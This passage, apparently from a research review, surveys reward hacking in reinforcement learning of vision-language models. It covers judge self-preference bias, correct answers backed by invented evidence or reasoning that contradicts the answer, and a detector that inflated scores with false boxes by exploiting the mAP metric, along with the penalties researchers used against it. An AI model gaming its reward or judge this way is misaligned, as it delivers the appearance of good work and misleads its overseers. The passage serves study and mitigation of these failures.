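For the charts, Qwen3-VL-235B was both the judge that rated how well responses were supported during training and the oracle that measured failures afterward. Some of the drop in failures may be closer agreement with this judge, including its mistakes. An oracle from another developer would be a better test, for the same reason that cross-metric audits of image generators use scores outside the training reward.

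Chart answers can also be checked against known values, which avoids the problem. Yao and colleagues checked answers this way while rewarding only format. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value.

### How far to trust a VLM as the oracle

Even on the safety questions, where the oracle took no part in training, Qwen models assigned the risk levels, wrote the reference answers and judged the responses of other Qwen models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs rate their own and one another's image captions, and adjusted for caption quality and how generous each judge was. All 12 favoured their own captions. Among four Qwen-based models, 9 of the 12 ratings of one another were also higher than expected, where chance alone would give about 6. This is modest evidence that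 Qwen-based models favour one another, and it concerns captions, not answers to questions.

This bias could shift all the hacking rates without changing which reward looks best. It would be more serious if the oracle missed the failures that training produces.

Comparisons with human labels suggest that AI judges do well on narrow questions. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a Qwen judge agreed with the human majority 91.8 percent of the time on whether a trained VLM's reasoning matched its final answer. In *$R^3$* (2026), which trains robots to reason in words, a Qwen judge matched the human majority on 90 of 100 responses, while individual annotators matched it on an average of 94.7. But those 100 responses came from the model before reinforcement learning could have taught it to exploit the judge.

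*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) covers a harder task, long image descriptions, and tests the judge after training. The researchers collected 160 images with human-written descriptions and had Gemini 3 Pro look for invented claims and missing facts in a trained model's output. Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87 percent correct. Without the human descriptions, Gemini found 0.97 invented claims per image in the same output instead of 1.52, and 0.44 missing facts instead of 0.80. A VLM without a good reference can therefore overlook a large share of errors. Yao and colleagues gave their oracle a reference answer, but another model had written it.

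In the same study, researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using the judge's overall impression, a single score from 0 to 10, as the reward. Its descriptions became much shorter, with fewer invented claims but more missing facts. On a separate benchmark, its score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 when the judge had no reference description. The score rose to 49.8 when the reward was instead based on Gemini's checks of individual differences from a reference description.

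### Right answers with invented evidence

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that guesses correctly scores the same as one that reads the chart. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the trained model answers a chart question correctly but cites visual evidence that isn't in the chart.

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for correct multiple-choice answers in the right format, then tested it on questions about where objects are. The trained model's accuracy was 65.2 percent, compared with 64.2 percent for the original model, but its reasoning contradicted its final answer in 26.1 percent of responses. In one response, the reasoning supported "lamp" but the final answer was "box". An AI judge also rated more than a quarter of the model's claims about the pictures as inaccurate.

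Simply adding the judge's scores to the reward made the reasoning more consistent but lowered accuracy. Kancheti and colleagues instead set a minimum $\tau$ for each score and adjusted its weight $\lambda$ after every batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\tau - \bar{c}),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the batch average and $\eta$ a step size. The weight grows while the model falls short of the minimum and shrinks once the model exceeds it. They computed the consistency score only on correct answers, because otherwise the model could raise it with coherent wrong ones. Inconsistent responses fell to 1.7 percent. As with the charts, AI judgements served both as the reward and as the measure, but accuracy also improved slightly over ordinary GRPO, and that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the reasoning.

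People can also provide the standard for good reasoning. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained VLMs to answer questions about large pictures by zooming in on parts of them. On one hard benchmark, rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by 28.6 percent, but the judged quality of the search behind correct answers fell by 8.4 percent. Average search quality over six benchmarks, however, hardly changed.

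The researchers then recorded how people moved the mouse and zoomed while answering 1,104 of the training questions. A VLM judge compared the model's search with the human one and scored the model's search between 0 and 1. The researchers multiplied this score by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess after a poor search now received a lower reward than a correct answer after a good one. The 4B Qwen model averaged 44.3 percent accuracy with this reward and 34.0 percent with the answer-only reward. The original model, answering without zooming, had reached 40.1 percent.

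When a reward checks only one part of the reasoning, the model can do badly on the rest. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for marking the right regions repeated the same findings, while one rewarded only for correct findings attached them to the wrong regions.

### Extra boxes in object detection

Computing the reward from ground-truth labels doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to draw boxes around objects in pictures. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of how well the predicted boxes match the true ones.

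The usual program for computing mAP ignores any category that has no true box in the picture. If the prompt asks for cats, dogs and horses and the picture contains only a cat, false boxes for dogs and horses do not lower the score. The model learned to report objects from every category, often several times over, and performed worse than it had before training.

To fix this, Shen and colleagues multiplied the reward by

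$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{number of true boxes}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right).$$

If a picture has 3 objects and the model draws 12 boxes, it keeps only a quarter of the reward.

| Training reward | COCO subset (mAP) | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| mAP with the penalty | 21.1 | 31.0 |

The COCO test required the model to look for all 80 categories and counted false boxes for absent ones, and OVDEval corrects for inflated precision scores. Both could therefore reveal the problem. The penalty applies to extra boxes but not to missing ones, and may make a model too cautious. In the 7B version, the share of predicted boxes that were correct rose by about 20 percentage points, but the share of true objects found rose by only 8 points.
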